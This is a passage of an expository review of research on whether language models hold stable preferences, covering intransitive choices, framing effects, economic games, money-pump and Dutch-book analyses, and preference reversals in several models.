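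The test applies to any agent that has one ranking and adds independent random noise to each option's value. If such an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C. All seven models broke this rule more than sampling error would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

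Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several coherent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. If it were equally likely to use the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, it would pick A over B two-thirds of the time, because A is above B in two of the three. For the same reason, it would pick B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle, although no single ranking contains one.

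They fitted a statistical model of this kind, in which ranking *k* chooses item *i* over item *j* with probability

α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) / (1 + exp(θ*ⱼₖ* − θ*ᵢₖ*))

where θ*ᵢₖ* is the item's score in that ranking and α*ₖ* is the chance of tossing a coin instead. Allowing up to five rankings predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

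Half-lives are a matter of fact, so it is hard to interpret a model's rankings of them as values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest American city, third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. It took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, but only about two and a half for its answers about moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues call the factual cases "structured confusion", meaning errors tied to particular items. The same confusion could affect moral choices, which have no answer key to check against.

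The number of rankings also doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, while GPT-OSS 20B needed nearly four, yet Gemma 4's choices broke the rule by slightly more within a fixed wording and order. Random errors that affect several items together could also break the rule, and Chawla and colleagues did not separate these from multiple rankings. Their experiment therefore rules out a single ranking with independent random errors, but it does not establish which other explanation is correct.

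### Hiding the social setting

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) changed the story around a problem but kept its mathematics the same. They gave open models a version of the dictator game in which player A offers a share *p* of a pot to player B. A selfish A should offer nothing, because A keeps everything if B refuses, but most models offered close to half.

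To measure this apparent generosity, they fitted the utility function

(1 − *p*) − *a* max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *b* max(2*p* − 1, 0)

where *a* is the dislike of keeping more than half and *b* the dislike of giving away more than half. Below an even split, raising the offer by one point costs A one point of money but reduces the penalty for greed by 2*a* points. An agent should therefore offer half if *a* is above ½. The estimates were about 1.5 or higher for every fitted model except Llama 4 Maverick, at about 0.17. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so its answers did not vary enough for an estimate.

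The models' stated reasons suggest that some of them confused this game with the better-known ultimatum game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40–50% are "commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game a refusal costs A nothing. If this was the real reason, the fitted dislike of greed partly measures a misunderstanding that came from the economics literature.

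Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount of *p* on a position worth $100,000, or sell at the full price if the buyer refused. Offers moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell all the way to zero. The models' written reasoning suggested that the disguise worked partly by making them draw less on training text about such games.

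But the disguise also changed who would benefit. Someone who cares about fairness might split a windfall with another person and still refuse to sell currency at half price. Cook and colleagues note that people also give less to recipients who are more socially distant. We would expect the drop in giving whether a model had a stable preference for fairness between people or had partly memorised the experiment, so the drop does not favour either account.

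They also changed the models' internal activity directly. They measured how it differed between prompts that described the model as "rationally optimizing" and as "fair and equitable", then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered. Using a difference measured on the currency trade shifted offers in the ordinary game, towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other. This shows that changing something inside the model that affects both tasks can change its allocations. It does not show that the original allocations were arbitrary, just as a drug that makes someone more generous would not show that they had no previous attitude to money.

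Cook and colleagues' job-search task is more revealing because it includes choices that no degree of patience can justify. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a wage offer. Accepting ends the search and pays that wage every day from then on. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest offer a model accepts implies a discount factor, the value today of a dollar tomorrow. But nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no worker should do, since refusing pays more every day.

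The larger models usually had a recognisable threshold, but the patience it implied depended on the scenario. With other conditions equal, Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor was about 0.18 when the prompt described selling a financial asset and 0.64 when it described looking for a job. Between the same two scenarios, Phi 4's fell from 0.58 to 0.20. Steering for risk tolerance moved Phi 4's apparent patience over a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3's.

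These numbers probably do not measure patience. The job-search prompt told the models to maximise lifetime income, so the only reason to discount later income was the stated chance of dying. A discount factor of 0.2 would then mean that a model had failed to solve the problem. Many models recognised the textbook version of the task, and Cook and colleagues suggest that this knowledge may explain the difference between the stories. But if the models had applied a formula they remembered, their answers in the job story should have converged, and the estimates there still ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8.

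### The comparison with people

People also respond to wording. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1981 that many people switch from the certain option to the gamble when a problem describes deaths instead of lives saved, and later experiments have repeatedly found the same effect. Chandramouli and Gernand gave their scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened no cards or one, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios, a smaller gap than any of the six models showed without cards. The comparison with the models is only rough, because the students saw different topics in the two wordings and always saw the gain scenarios first.

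An effect of wording doesn't prove that a model has no preferences, because by that standard people would have none either. Near-indifference could reasonably explain the effect in both, particularly in a problem whose two options save the same number of lives on average.

The fact that people also change their answers does not excuse a model when the question is whether an agent answers equivalent versions of a task the same way. A person who answers the two versions differently also fails that test, and both lose any benefit that depends on passing it. The comparison with people also doesn't excuse effects that people barely show. For example, reversing the price statement lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency far more than people's.

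Human-like framing effects in a model are weak evidence that it has human-like preferences, because it could have learned the effects from its training text. For people, there is other evidence of preferences, such as what they spend their own money on year after year.

Chawla and colleagues found that human votes on the moral dilemmas also split into about two and a half rankings. That split may come from pooling the votes of many people who each had one ranking, whereas all of a model's answers came from the same model.

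### Which explanations survive

None of the four explanations fits all the data by itself. Models rank broad outcomes consistently across contexts, which conflicts with the idea that they generally lack preferences. Misunderstanding alone does not explain why the most capable model Trhlik and colleagues tested changed its answers most, or why subjective rankings changed more than factual ones.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted. The share choosing one option was 4.3% under one description and 68.8% under the other. Random tie-breaking would have given similar shares both times. Near-indifference is harder to exclude, because a weak preference and a consistent cue can together produce a large swing. The wording may also have changed what the models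 expected others to do, which matters in a vote that succeeds only if enough others join in, so the swing doesn't necessarily mean that their preferences changed.

Near-indifference doesn't explain cases like GPT-OSS 20B's cycle, which included a strong choice in the wrong direction. The remaining explanations are that the model has several rankings, that it makes errors tied to particular items, or both. Chawla and colleagues suggest checking the rankings against the models' written reasoning or internal activity, which could help distinguish these explanations.

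## Whether consistency on separate choices protects against a money pump

A model with one stable ranking of outcomes should refuse any series of trades that would leave it with the same goods and less money, however the offers are worded. If a model's consistency comes from learned economics instead, it is protected only when the offers come in a format that triggers the right rule. Scores on budget tasks can't show which account is right, because GARP compares choices made separately, and an agent can pass it and still lose money in a series of trades.

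### Three contracts and the money pump index

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from 1955. An academic has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The alternatives are an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first carries more prestige for slightly less money, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The dean charges $20 for each swap. The academic pays to go from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Each swap seemed worth $20 by itself, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

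*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) applied the idea to shopping. In the first section's worked example, an agent spent 100 on (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and 100 on (35, 30) at prices (2, 1). In each round, a trader could sell the agent the bundle it wants and buy the other bundle at that round's prices. The trader would receive 100 and pay 95 in the first round, then receive 100 and pay 80 in the second. Having bought and sold each bundle once, the trader would have no goods left over and a gain of 25. The money pump index divides this gain by the agent's total spending, which gives 25/200, or 12.5%.

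The CCEI for the same choices is 0.95, which suggests a smaller problem. It depends only on the smaller gain in the loop, 5, and ignores the 20 the trader gains in the other round. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three choices in which the trader breaks even twice and gains a lot in the third round. The CCEI for this cycle is 1, but the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Their example relies on exact ties, but if the trader made a tiny gain in each of the first two rounds instead, the CCEI would still be almost 1 and the money pump index would hardly change.

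One set of choices can contain many cycles, and Echenique and colleagues' index summarises them by their mean or median gain. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, give an example in which a slight change to one choice removes some violations but raises the average gain from 1.5 to 2, because the smaller pumps are no longer counted. They prefer to measure the most a trader could extract in total without losing money in any round. The average is also hard to calculate. With 25 rounds, as in Chen and colleagues' budget tasks, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of ten choices alone, so Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates it from random samples.

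The trader in a money pump is usually hypothetical. Echenique and colleagues studied two years of food purchases by 494 American households and found that 396 violated GARP. By their money pump index, a trader could typically have extracted about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month, from these households, but no one did. Errors in the recorded prices could also explain the violations.

Kader shows how to turn such purchases into trades that the agent might accept. When the agent chose (20, 40), it could have bought (35, 30) and had 5 left over. It should therefore be willing to pay at least 5 to swap (35, 30) for (20, 40) at those prices. By the same reasoning, it should be willing to pay at least 20 to swap back when the prices change. This assumes that the agent treats an offer to swap bundles like a fresh purchase, which a budget task doesn't test.

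### Gains that are possible when GARP holds

If the agent's second choice is (33, 34) instead of (35, 30), GARP holds. The new bundle still costs 100 at prices (2, 1), but it would have cost 101 in the first round, when the agent had only 100 to spend, so we can't infer from the first choice how the agent ranks the two bundles. The trader can still make money by trading in both rounds.

| Agent's second choice | Trader's gain in round 1 | Trader's gain in round 2 | Total | GARP |
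|---|---|---|---|---|
| (35, 30) | 5 | 20 | 25 | Violated |
| (33, 34) | −1 | 20 | 19 | Satisfied |

Lanier and colleagues explain the difference. GARP rules out only pumps in which the trader never loses money in any round. To rule out every pump, including those in which the trader accepts a loss in one round to make a larger gain in another, the choices must also fit a *quasilinear* utility function. An agent with such a function maximises

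*U*(bundle) − money spent

so an extra unit of money is worth the same to it in every round. The two conditions are equivalent: a set of choices is free of all such gains exactly when some quasilinear function fits it.

Afriat's inequalities show how far the new choices are from meeting this condition. Here they are U₂ ≤ U₁ + λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 20λ₂, so λ₁ must be at least 20 times λ₂. A well-behaved utility function can fit the choices, but only if extra money is worth at least 20 times as much to the agent in the first round as in the second.

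Lanier and colleagues describe a consumer who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). A trader could lose 2 in the first period, gain 4 in the second and come out 2 ahead. Buying more when prices are higher would be strange in an ordinary week, but it isn't necessarily irrational. The goods might be festive ones, which the consumer wants more of during the holidays even though they cost more then.

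The agent has an even better excuse in a budget task, because it has to spend 100 in each round. To buy the same two bundles more cheaply, it would have to buy (33, 34) in the first round, which it can't afford. The trader gets the 19 by moving money between rounds, which the agent can't do.

Some agents that pass GARP are also protected from this kind of trading. This is true of an agent whose budget is the same in every round and who would buy goods in the same proportions with a larger budget. Extra money is then worth the same to the agent in every round, as measured by the logarithm of a suitable utility function. The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo imply that its proportions wouldn't change with its budget. To the extent that the model followed these functions in the standard format, a trader could gain nothing by moving between its rounds.

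### A pump that switches formats

That protection ends when the trader can change the format. A model that follows the earlier rule of splitting points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt would pass GARP in either format. But from the same budget, it chooses (225, 25) when the prompt states rates of return and (75, 75) when it states prices, as if it were maximising √*x* + √*y* in the first format and the smaller of *x* and *y* in the second.

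Suppose this model holds (75, 75), and a trader who is stating rates offers it (220, 24). The value of √*x* + √*y* rises from about 17.3 to 19.7, so the model accepts. The trader then switches to stating prices and offers (74, 74) in return. The smaller quantity rises from 24 to 74, so the model accepts again. It now has one unit less of each good than it started with.

The trader could take much more. The model would also accept (171, 19) for its original bundle, and then (20, 20) for (171, 19). After these two trades, each an improvement by the standard the model applied at the time, it would lose almost three-quarters of each good.

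Combining the two original choices in one GARP test wouldn't reveal the danger, because the model could be indifferent between them. Combining answers from different budgets works better. For example, the earlier pair of choices, where a model misapplied the proportional rule on one budget and applied it correctly on another, has a money pump index of about 6.5%.

Andrews suggests giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing its consistency within that role, since different roles may reasonably lead to different choices. But he says a test should also describe the same formal problem in several ways, and that contradictions between the answers "count". A budget task run in one format at a time doesn't test for these contradictions.

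Several assumptions turn the two bundles into accepted trades:

- The model must actually prefer the bundle it chose in each format, rather than be indifferent.
- The preference must be strong enough to survive the trader's fee. A model that is nearly indifferent may follow the format when the bundles are equally good, but a trader could take very little from it before it refused.
- The rule that governs how the model divides points must also govern whether it swaps one bundle for another.

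The last assumption is doubtful for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that inspired the example, because its printed choices between final amounts mostly contradicted the functions fitted to how it divided points. The model might give the same answer to an offer that listed two bundles, however the trader had been stating prices, so the trader would probably have to make it reallocate its points each time to run the pump.

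### What any pump requires of the agent

The agent must also see the options as the same each time they appear. An agent might swap B for "A with less money" but refuse to swap it for "A with less money, when I could have kept A for free". Gustafsson replies that if agents could draw such distinctions without limit, no set of choices would be inconsistent. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them.

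By that standard, 75 units of each good are the same outcome whether the prompt states rates or prices. It is less clear whether outcomes are the same across Trhlik and colleagues' contexts, since a choice made for a news article and one made for a vlog may share no option that a trader could buy back.

Foresight is another defence. In the version of the three-contract pump that Gustafsson calls standard, only the last swap costs money. An academic who knows the dean's whole plan can reason backwards. Once they held B, they would pay to swap it for A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the fee. They prefer C to that, so they take C, refuse to swap it for B, and pay nothing.

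But the dean can put the offers in a different order. The academic holds A and can pay $20 to keep it and end the meeting. If they refuse, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if they refuse that too, he will offer C. They would accept the last offer because they prefer C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave them with C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept B. This means that refusing to pay would leave them with B, and they would rather pay $20 and keep A. Because they look ahead, they pay $20 to keep a contract they already had.

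Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the series, so his argument doesn't apply directly to a model whose preferences change with the wording. Such a model would rather keep (75, 75) than finish with (74, 74) by either standard, so it could avoid the two-step swap if it foresaw where the trades would end. To foresee that, it would have to predict that a change of wording would change its preferences. Even then, a model that held (225, 25) and was reading rates might pay to stop the trader from making the next offer in prices, just as the academic pays to end the meeting.

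The third defence is to let the past influence the present choice. An agent could plan to keep A and then stick to the plan, which is called *resolute choice*. Gustafsson examines six versions and rejects them all. If the agent follows the plan while preferring to abandon it, it chooses against its own preferences. If it changes its preferences to match the plan, it concedes that the original ones were a problem. If it refuses the last swap because it would hate to have been pumped, it bases its choice on a sunk cost, since it can no longer keep A for free.

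These objections concern whether the agent is rational, and don't show that it would lose money. Gustafsson separates the two questions, and isn't troubled by evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely. A model that remembers its earlier trades and refuses to complete the cycle keeps its money, whether or not refusing is rational. Its refusal would be poor evidence of stable preferences, because an agent with cyclic preferences could refuse in the same way.

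### Incomplete preferences

People who write about advanced AI often argue that an agent must behave like an expected-utility maximiser or risk avoidable losses. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes this. The results of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show which axioms an agent must satisfy to count as an expected-utility maximiser, but they aren't about exploitation. Dutch book theorems are, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments connect preferences to exploitation, but they need further assumptions about how agents choose.

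Thornley concentrates on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Such a *preferential gap* seems to expose an agent to a money pump. An agent that holds the egg might swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it has no preference against either trade.

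The agent can protect itself by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It may still trade the egg for the album, but it then refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles and it can foresee the trades on offer. By contrast, resolute choice requires the academic to refuse a contract they prefer at some point.

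Language models seem likely to have gaps in their preferences, and some of the neutral answers in Mahajan and colleagues' study may well be examples. If so, a model can lack a complete ranking and still be safe from money pumps.

However, the policy requires memory, and a model that answers each offer in a fresh conversation has no record of what it has turned down. The policy would protect the format-switching model's goods, but only by making it act against its current preference. After the first swap, the model would have to refuse (74, 74) because it had given up (75, 75), even though the format has just led it to prefer (74, 74) to what it holds.

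### Goldstein's argument that models must be exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein claims that the architecture of language models guarantees that someone can exploit them. He argues that picking the most likely words to follow a question about value is a different task from picking the most valuable option, and that no amount of training can turn one into the other.

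His first example is a Dutch book. A and B are events that can't both happen, and a model divides its confidence among three views of their chances.

| View | Model's confidence in it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model gives its most probable answer to each question, which is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B", its answer is 30%, which has a probability of 0.6 because the chance is 30% under both the second and third views. If the model trades $100 bets at these odds, it pays $30 for a bet on A and $40 for a bet on B, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so it loses $40. A person with the same doubts could average the three views and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of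 the first two.

His money pump has the same structure. Suppose the model's answers reflect the ranking A-B-C with probability 0.4, and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A with probability 0.2 each. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. If it always gives the most probable answer, it will pay for each swap in turn. Chawla and colleagues similarly explain cycles in real models as the result of a model drawing on several rankings.

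The example is sound, but it doesn't support the word "never". Goldstein is wrong to claim that a cycle is certain to appear once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. For example, if the rankings A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, none has a majority. The model still picks A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C every time, so its more likely choices don't form a cycle.

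More generally, a model could give each option a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives and choose the higher-scoring one more often. Its most probable answers would then always follow the order of the scores. Most of Buchanan and Foster's models came close to this in their portfolio choices. Goldstein mentions models of this kind in a footnote and leaves them for later work. Such models are a counterexample to the claim that next-word probabilities can't have the structure of a preference.

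If a model instead draws its answers at random, his case is stronger in one way, because any uncertainty will occasionally produce a cycle, but this doesn't guarantee a loss. In his example, such a model would accept all three swaps only about 22% of the time. A model that ranked A above B and B above C, and followed this ranking 99% of the time, would complete the cycle about once in 100 attempts.

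The argument also rests on two premises about the probabilities. One is that the model is uncertain about what it prefers. Goldstein defends this on the grounds that text about preferences varies and that training discourages extreme predictions. But training rewards confident predictions when the answer is predictable. He also sets aside later training on human feedback as irrelevant, although such training can make a model favour one answer even where ordinary text would vary. Several of the models that Bini and colleagues tested never varied their answers to the pair of gambles, so a model's uncertainty about a given choice should be measured rather than assumed.

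The other premise is *semantic coherence*, which requires the probabilities that a model gives to answers to fit the meanings of the questions. If it says "yes" to a question with probability 0.4, it should say "no" to the negated question with probability 0.4. Goldstein considers a model that deliberately breaks this rule. It could answer some questions first and make its other answers agree, for example by deriving its choice between A and C from its choices between A and B and between B and C. He objects that this would make the model worse at predicting text, but accepts that it may be possible. Semantic coherence is also a requirement for ideal rationality, and failing to meet it may make a model more or less exploitable.

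A different reply is that a model might have coherent beliefs and desires that its answers fail to express. Mazeika and colleagues give this some support, since they were able to predict utilities from internal activity. Goldstein answers that such states don't count as beliefs unless they guide action in the right way. Even if Goldstein is wrong, these states wouldn't protect the model from a trader, who deals only with its answers.

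The most important reply concerns memory, because Goldstein's examples put each question in a separate conversation. He agrees that when a model can see its earlier answers, nothing in its architecture prevents it from keeping later ones consistent with them. He suggests that each conversation may then contain its own agent, whose preferences settle during the conversation and disappear when it ends.

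An agent of that kind would not fit the stable-preference account, which requires the same ordering from one conversation to the next. It could refuse every pump within a conversation and still lose money to a trader who started a new conversation for each offer. Wang and colleagues kept earlier answers visible during their standard budget tasks, so either this kind of agent or one with stable preferences could have produced the near-perfect scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in that format.

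## What happens when models face linked bets and repeated trades

Most losses reported for language models are hypothetical. Researchers ask a model separate questions, find answers that conflict, and calculate what a trader could have made from the conflict. A model accepting one losing trade after another would be stronger evidence, because it could have refused once the losses appeared. But a model can also lose money in a trading game just by playing badly, which is weak evidence about its preferences.

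### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose one gamble offers an 80% chance of $10 and another a 25% chance of $32, so both are worth $8 on average. A model that chooses the first, but would sell the first for $7 and the second for $9, ranks the gambles in one order when choosing and the opposite order when pricing.

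A trader could exploit this reversal in three steps:

1. Sell the model the riskier gamble for $9.
2. Offer to swap it for the safer gamble, which the model prefers.
3. Buy the safer gamble back for $7.

The model then has neither gamble and $2 less than it started with. The first step assumes that the model would pay as much for a gamble as it would ask when selling it, and people usually won't. The trader doesn't need that assumption if the model already owns the riskier gamble. The trader can give the model the safer gamble in exchange for the riskier one, then buy the safer one back for $7. The model has then given up the riskier gamble, which it would have priced at $9, for $7.

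In a preregistered 2026 experiment, a researcher tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for such reversals. The test used 28 pairs of gambles like the one above, plus eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the researcher asked each model which gamble it preferred and, separately, the price at which it would sell each one. Every question went into a new conversation. Three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions brought the total to 25,920 calls.

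Two of the formats gave the probabilities as decimals or as fractions, and the third described the gambles as things the model owned. To measure inconsistency, let *c* be the share of runs in which a model chose the safer gamble, and *v* the chance that it priced the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the disagreement rate is 59%. Some of that could be chance, since the choices and prices come from separate runs. But at least 45% of the pairs must disagree however the runs are paired, because that is the difference between *c* (80%) and *v* (35%).

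These are the averages for the four models in the decimal format:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The models' reversals mostly went in the same direction as people's. A model that answered at random would also reverse about 50% of the time in total, but equally often in each direction. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles in general.

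All four models were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.7 improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Total disagreement fell by almost 18 points, while the minimum disagreement fell by 7. Most of the improvement therefore came from models varying less between runs, and the rest came from their choices and prices agreeing more.

A model that correctly applied one ranking of gambles in both tasks would not produce this pattern. Near-indifference could still explain part of it, because some pairs had almost equal expected values. Asking for a price may draw attention to the size of the prize, while asking for a choice may draw attention to the chance of winning. If this shift in attention changes the answer only when the model is nearly indifferent, a trader would gain little from exploiting it.

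The models may also have learned the reversal from text about the well-known original experiments. That would fit a broad version of the learned-economics account, in which models imitate both human behavior and textbook advice. It fits less well with the idea that reasoning models apply the expected-value formula to every gamble, unless the remaining reversals were all on pairs of nearly equal value. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also involved no trades, so the pump above is a calculation from the models' answers.

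### Dutch books built from separate answers

Stated probabilities can conflict in the same way, and a trader can exploit the conflict with a Dutch book like the one in Goldstein's example. A model that gives an event a 50% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about political, economic and other events, and put each question in a separate chat. Ten scenarios paired an event with its opposite, ten used a series of six thresholds, and ten described the same event in two ways. These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, with the profit a trader could guarantee by trading one contract of each kind:

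| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% | 5 cents |
| Will Nvidia's share price close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 80% | Will it close below $140? | 90% | At least 10 cents |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 7 cents |

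In the first row, the trader sells the model both contracts for $1.05 and pays out exactly $1. In the second, the trader sells the model the $140 contract for 90 cents and buys the $150 contract from it for 80 cents. Any price below $140 is also below $150, so whenever the trader has to pay out on the $140 contract, the $150 contract covers the payment.

For almost every combination of model and test type, more than half of the scenarios produced a violation. The rate is high partly because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small. A series of six thresholds also allows 15 comparisons, and one answer out of order was enough to fail.

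The two questions in one pair weren't equivalent. One was whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the other was whether they would "strike down" the same restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen2.5-32B's answers of 70% and 60% were consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers of 30% and 35% conflict on that reading, because it gave striking down a higher probability than blocking.

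The India–Pakistan question is a better test of invariance, since "at least 1,000" and "four figures" differ only if deaths reach 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro more than tripled its estimate when the wording changed. But a single pair of answers can't show how much of the increase came from the wording and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

### How large the calculated losses are

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such losses in 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns on an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events, and the models were asked about each event in a separate session. The whole study, including the variations below, collected 365,100 answers.

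The measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee for each dollar staked. If the model gives event *i* the probability *pᵢ*, and the trader stakes *bᵢ* on it (a negative number for a bet against), the trader's profit in outcome *j* is

Σ*ᵢ* *bᵢ*(*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

where *Mᵢⱼ* is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. A computer searches for the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible, with the total stake capped at 1. If the answer is zero, some single set of probabilities fits everything the model said.

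In one case, a model put the chances of a stock landing in two neighbouring ranges at 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave 81.67% for the two ranges combined. The trader buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide one. This yields about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

The average profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

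These figures assume that the model would buy and sell at the same price, but real traders usually charge a margin. Because the stakes add up to 1, charging an extra *m* on every bet lowers the guaranteed profit by *m*. A margin of a quarter of a cent per $1 contract would be more than GPT-OSS-120B's average loss, although the loss was at least half a cent for 15 of the 100 stocks and dates. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 20 cents, which would make it hard to trade with.

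### Irrelevant details and linked questions

Andrews and Sarkar then varied GPT-OSS-120B's prompts by adding a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes significantly increased the loss. The worst were a note expressing optimism and one sharing the requester's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. In the worst cases, the loss rose about tenfold.

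The notes raised GPT-OSS-120B's loss about tenfold, from 0.2 cents per dollar, the lowest of all 15 models, to about 2 cents. That is still far below Mistral Small 3.2's loss without any notes. Andrews and Sarkar tried the notes only on GPT-OSS-120B, so other models could be more or less sensitive.

The 70% remark may work by pulling every answer in the same direction. Suppose a model would normally give 30% for an event and 70% for its opposite. If the remark raises the first answer to 40% and leaves the second at 70%, the answers add up to 110%, and a trader can profit by selling the model both contracts. Some notes could reasonably change a forecast, since optimism about a stock might be well founded, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite should still add up to 100%.

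Relevant information didn't always help either. The loss fell when the prompt stated how often past returns had landed in each range. It rose when the prompt told the model to count the returns itself and use the proportions as a starting point, possibly because the model had to recount 60 numbers in every session and could get a different result each time. The company's name and a news headline also raised the loss.

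Questions that linked two stocks or several days produced larger losses than questions about one stock on one day. The larger number of questions was not the only cause, because losses still rose when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events the same but chose events with closer logical links.

Random variation explains little of this, because GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated the same inconsistent set of probabilities. It gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging its answers lowered the loss only modestly.

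### Seeing the other questions

In both studies, most of the inconsistency disappeared when a model saw related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, its loss fell to about the level that rounding alone would cause. When Filbry and colleagues kept the earlier questions and answers in the chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

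This fits Goldstein's concession that a model can remain coherent within a conversation. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no common representation that persists between chats. A model that has just said 50% for a Democratic victory can answer the opposite question by subtracting from 100%. It can do this if it knows the rule, even if it had no settled view about the election before the conversation began.

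The pattern therefore looks more like learned rules than stable beliefs. However, the dispute about budget tasks is about preferences, and a model with perfectly stable preferences could still accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, because it misjudged the odds.

Andrews points out that, conversely, a model could have coherent probabilities and rational preferences but fail to combine them when it chooses. He recommends a test by Echenique and Saito that checks probabilities and preferences together. A set of portfolio choices passes if one set of beliefs and one utility function that gives no extra value to risk itself could explain them all.

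A model's decisions can also differ from its stated probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose eliciting both from a model and testing whether they agree. Without such a test, a stated probability of 50% doesn't establish that the model would pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Andrews and Sarkar similarly caution that their own figures are a measure of incoherence, because no one could trade on the forecasts.

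### Whether any model has accepted the losing trades

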